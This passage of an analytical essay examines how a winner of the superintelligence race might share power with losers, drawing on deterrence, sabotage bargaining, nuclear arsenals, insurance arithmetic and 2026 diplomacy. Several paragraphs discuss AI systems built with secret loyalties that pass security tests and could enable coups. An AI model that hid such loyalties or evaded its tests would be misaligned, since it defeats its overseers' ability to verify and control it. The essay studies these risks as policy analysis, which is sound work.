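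Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so no single moment would justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague warnings can still deter, and that the danger comes from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They are partly right, because a frightened state may attack even without a doctrine that calls for it, but a doctrine could make the attack seem more legitimate.

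The two sides also disagree about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them so that nobody expects an attack to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it. Dung worries that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a deterrent.

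The share a leader must offer a rival to prevent sabotage depends on how well the leader is protected against it. Suppose the leader is certain to win if nobody interferes. Sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of success, which would restart the race at even odds. Whether or not it succeeds, it has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a war that ruins both sides. If the whole prize is worth 1, sabotage is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24 to the rival and leaves the leader with 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. Both sides would therefore prefer a deal that guarantees the rival any share of the prize between 0.24 and 0.44.

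If the rival thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the leader will keep its promise, it will demand a promised share of at least 0.48. A leader that meant to keep its word would refuse, because it is willing to give up only 0.44. If the leader hardens its data centres until sabotage has only a 10 per cent chance of success, a believable promise of a 0.04 share would be enough. The leader therefore has reason to finish the defences before it bargains, and the rival has reason to strike before they are finished.

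*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that preventive war over AI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, but Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The winner of a race for advanced AI might therefore share its wealth generously and still use force against anyone who tried to build a similar AI.

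### Insurance while the outcome is uncertain

While nobody knows who will win, a promise to share protects everyone who might lose. Suppose two parties each value a share *x* of the future at √*x*, so the first resources matter much more to them than later ones. An even chance of controlling everything is worth 0.5 to each party, while a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71. Even a guaranteed quarter would be as good as the gamble.

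The favourite can also benefit from an agreement. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would accept any guaranteed share above 64 per cent, and its rival would accept anything above 4 per cent. Agreeing therefore leaves a gain of 32 per cent of all resources for them to divide. Once the favourite has won, it no longer needs insurance against losing, so the parties have to make a binding agreement before then.

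Overconfidence can prevent the deal. If both parties think they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will demand more than 56 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. Mazarr describes a similar situation, in which American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest where using AI widely matters as much as having the best models. Each side may therefore see little need for insurance.

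Parties that value each additional unit of resources equally gain nothing from insurance itself, so their only reason to agree is to avoid a war or an uncontrolled AI.

### What the losers could still do

A weak country can protect itself from a much stronger one if it has nuclear weapons. Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is fairly secure against invasion because of its weapons. He argues that AI-driven economic growth would not change this. To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the winner of an AI race would still have to destroy all of the rival's weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

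Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or block retaliation with missile defences. A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried stores at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could test in realistic conditions. If an attack needed 5,000 steps to work and each had a 99.99 per cent chance of working, it would succeed only about 61 per cent of the time. Real plans include backups, but the defender can add decoys. A country facing excellent missile defences could hide bombs inside the attacker's territory or on the seabed. Fearon admits he does not know what anyone could do against an AI able to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

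Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence, and nobody can test their prediction or Fearon's in advance. Even if Fearon is right that deterrence would survive the first years after someone builds superintelligence, whoever built it could spend decades working on defences. A nuclear state that saw its deterrent fading would have the same reason to act early as any other declining power.

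Nuclear weapons are also better for keeping what a country has than for gaining more. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so others believe he might use his weapons to survive. They would be much less likely to believe he would start a nuclear war for a share of distant galaxies. A nuclear-armed Covenant could probably insist on being left alone in its valleys, but without such weapons it might not be able to insist even on that.

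Small groups may gain some leverage, however. Fearon expects AI to make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. A government might defeat any army and still be unable to stop a dozen people with a deadly virus. Sharing with a movement might reduce the number of people willing to use one, though it would not satisfy every member. A policy of paying whoever could make a virus would encourage others to try.

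The winner may also depend on its own people. Rulers today need soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, so they have to offer both groups something. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could end this dependence. Political and military leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, including military robots that pass security tests. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power in an established democracy.

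Even if one country wins, the winners could be a few people, with most of the country's citizens among the losers. In the Acemoglu and Robinson model, an elite has reason to share with the poor because the poor can revolt. Reliable robot police would remove that reason. But generals who knew that robots would soon replace them would have a strong motive to act against the ruler first, so a ruler planning to exclude them would face the greatest danger before the robots were ready.

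If power remains divided within the winning side, losers may find allies there. The Farmers might want to trade with the Covenant even if the Merchants would let it starve, and the Covenant could offer its support to whichever group treated it better. Each group might also want rules that protect losers, in case its partners turn on it next. A coup would remove these protections. Forethought similarly argues that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the best moral views.

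### Whether AI could make the winner keep its word

Delaney finds it hard to imagine the United States doing anything now that would bind it after it gained a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. One possible exception is to build a commitment into the AI. American systems could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and could also block anyone from creating a system without that restriction. He notes that the US government may not want to restrict itself that much.

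MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make ironclad contracts possible, which would let groups trade without trusting each other. If the coalition's army consisted of AI systems that would never help take back the Covenant's three provinces, the Covenant would no longer have to trust the coalition's future leaders.

The Covenant would still have to trust the systems. Its experts would need to check how the coalition trained them, confirm that they had no secret loyalties, and make sure that nobody could later replace them with more obedient ones. A coalition planning a coup could hide a secret loyalty from the Covenant in much the same way as from its own generals. The methods available in 2026 cannot rule this out. AI might help to develop better ones, but a system able to enforce a treaty against a superpower might arrive at about the same time as the decisive advantage,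 and if it came a year too late, the winner would have no need to sign.

In the meantime, the leader can hand over things that are hard to take back, or share control of the AI before it becomes powerful enough to enforce anything. A contract that nobody can break would also preserve mistakes and cruel terms as reliably as good ones.

### Sharing when it costs almost nothing

A winner that has nothing to fear might still share because sharing would take very little from it. By one common estimate, spacecraft leaving now could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Suppose a community's satisfaction from a share *x* of these resources is *x*/(*x* + 10⁻⁹), so that a billionth gives it half of all it wants. A share of one millionth would then give it 99.9 per cent of what it wants. A winner that valued resources in proportion to their amount would lose only one millionth of the value it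 could get by keeping everything.

The winner needs very little reason to give up such a small share. If it thought that excluding the community carried even a two-in-a-million risk of losing everything, and that a share would remove the risk, sharing would be worthwhile. This is still a strategic reason to include the community, but it is weak and applies only if the winner is less than completely secure.

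The same approach fails for parties that value an outcome in proportion to the resources they get. If a group wants as many happy minds as possible, a tenth of the universe gives it only a tenth of what it could have had. Two such groups with different ideas of happiness would compete for every galaxy unless they could find a way of life that both valued highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such an overlap unlikely when each view has very specific requirements.

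People may also become harder to satisfy as they get richer. Once they have everything they want from an ordinary good life, they may be left with desires that have no obvious limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival or filling space with monuments to themselves. Two parties might therefore find it easier to agree before either becomes enormously rich.

Great wealth does not reliably make people generous. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, they would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

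MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend setting aside resources for easily satisfied values, partly because nobody can be confident about which moral view is right. A winner who follows this advice is guarding against its own possible mistakes. It might also share because it thinks the losers deserve a decent life. Neither reason depends on what the losers could do in return, so both still apply when the strategic argument fails. But a share given for these reasons lasts only as long as the winner, or whoever takes over from it, still cares about them, so it is less secure than the share of a rival with nuclear weapons.

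Overwhelming power also weakens the excuse for a rotten compromise. A coalition that fears a ruinous war can say that it let the Covenant mistreat unbelievers to prevent something worse, but not if it could protect them with almost no sacrifice. The coalition could still give the Covenant land, schools and safety, but would have no strategic reason to give it power over anyone else.

### Who is taking part in December 2026

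Nobody has a decisive advantage yet. The strongest public AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a lead of a few months could grow quickly once AI research is fully automated. If they are right, governments have less time to make promises than the small gap suggests.

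The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. In November, after talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The talks include the two governments most able to race or sabotage each other. Every other country is outside them, including Russia, which has nuclear weapons and no comparable AI industry.

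The Paris Call of 9 November has almost the opposite membership. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first countries to sign, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on that list, though the declaration remains open to others. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

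Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of major economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would have countries agree to keep AI under human control. The G20 could bring the main rivals together because it includes the United States, China and Russia. Most smaller countries would have no seat of their own, and neither would Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

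These efforts mainly aim to prevent accidents and misuse. The Paris Call says AI should be "widely available to all", but it guarantees nobody a share of the wealth or power AI might create. If the promises were kept, a country that expects to lose the race would be safer, but it would still expect to lose.

An international project to build advanced AI could offer more, because its members would own part of the result. MacAskill is among those who have suggested modelling one on Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964. The United States began with 61 per cent of the ownership and shared the rest with other countries, which gave them a reason to join its network instead of building their own. A similar AI project could give American allies a real share while leaving China out. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat during the Cold War and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in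 1971. Intersputnik did little harm, but a rival project to build superintelligence would add a competitor to the race.
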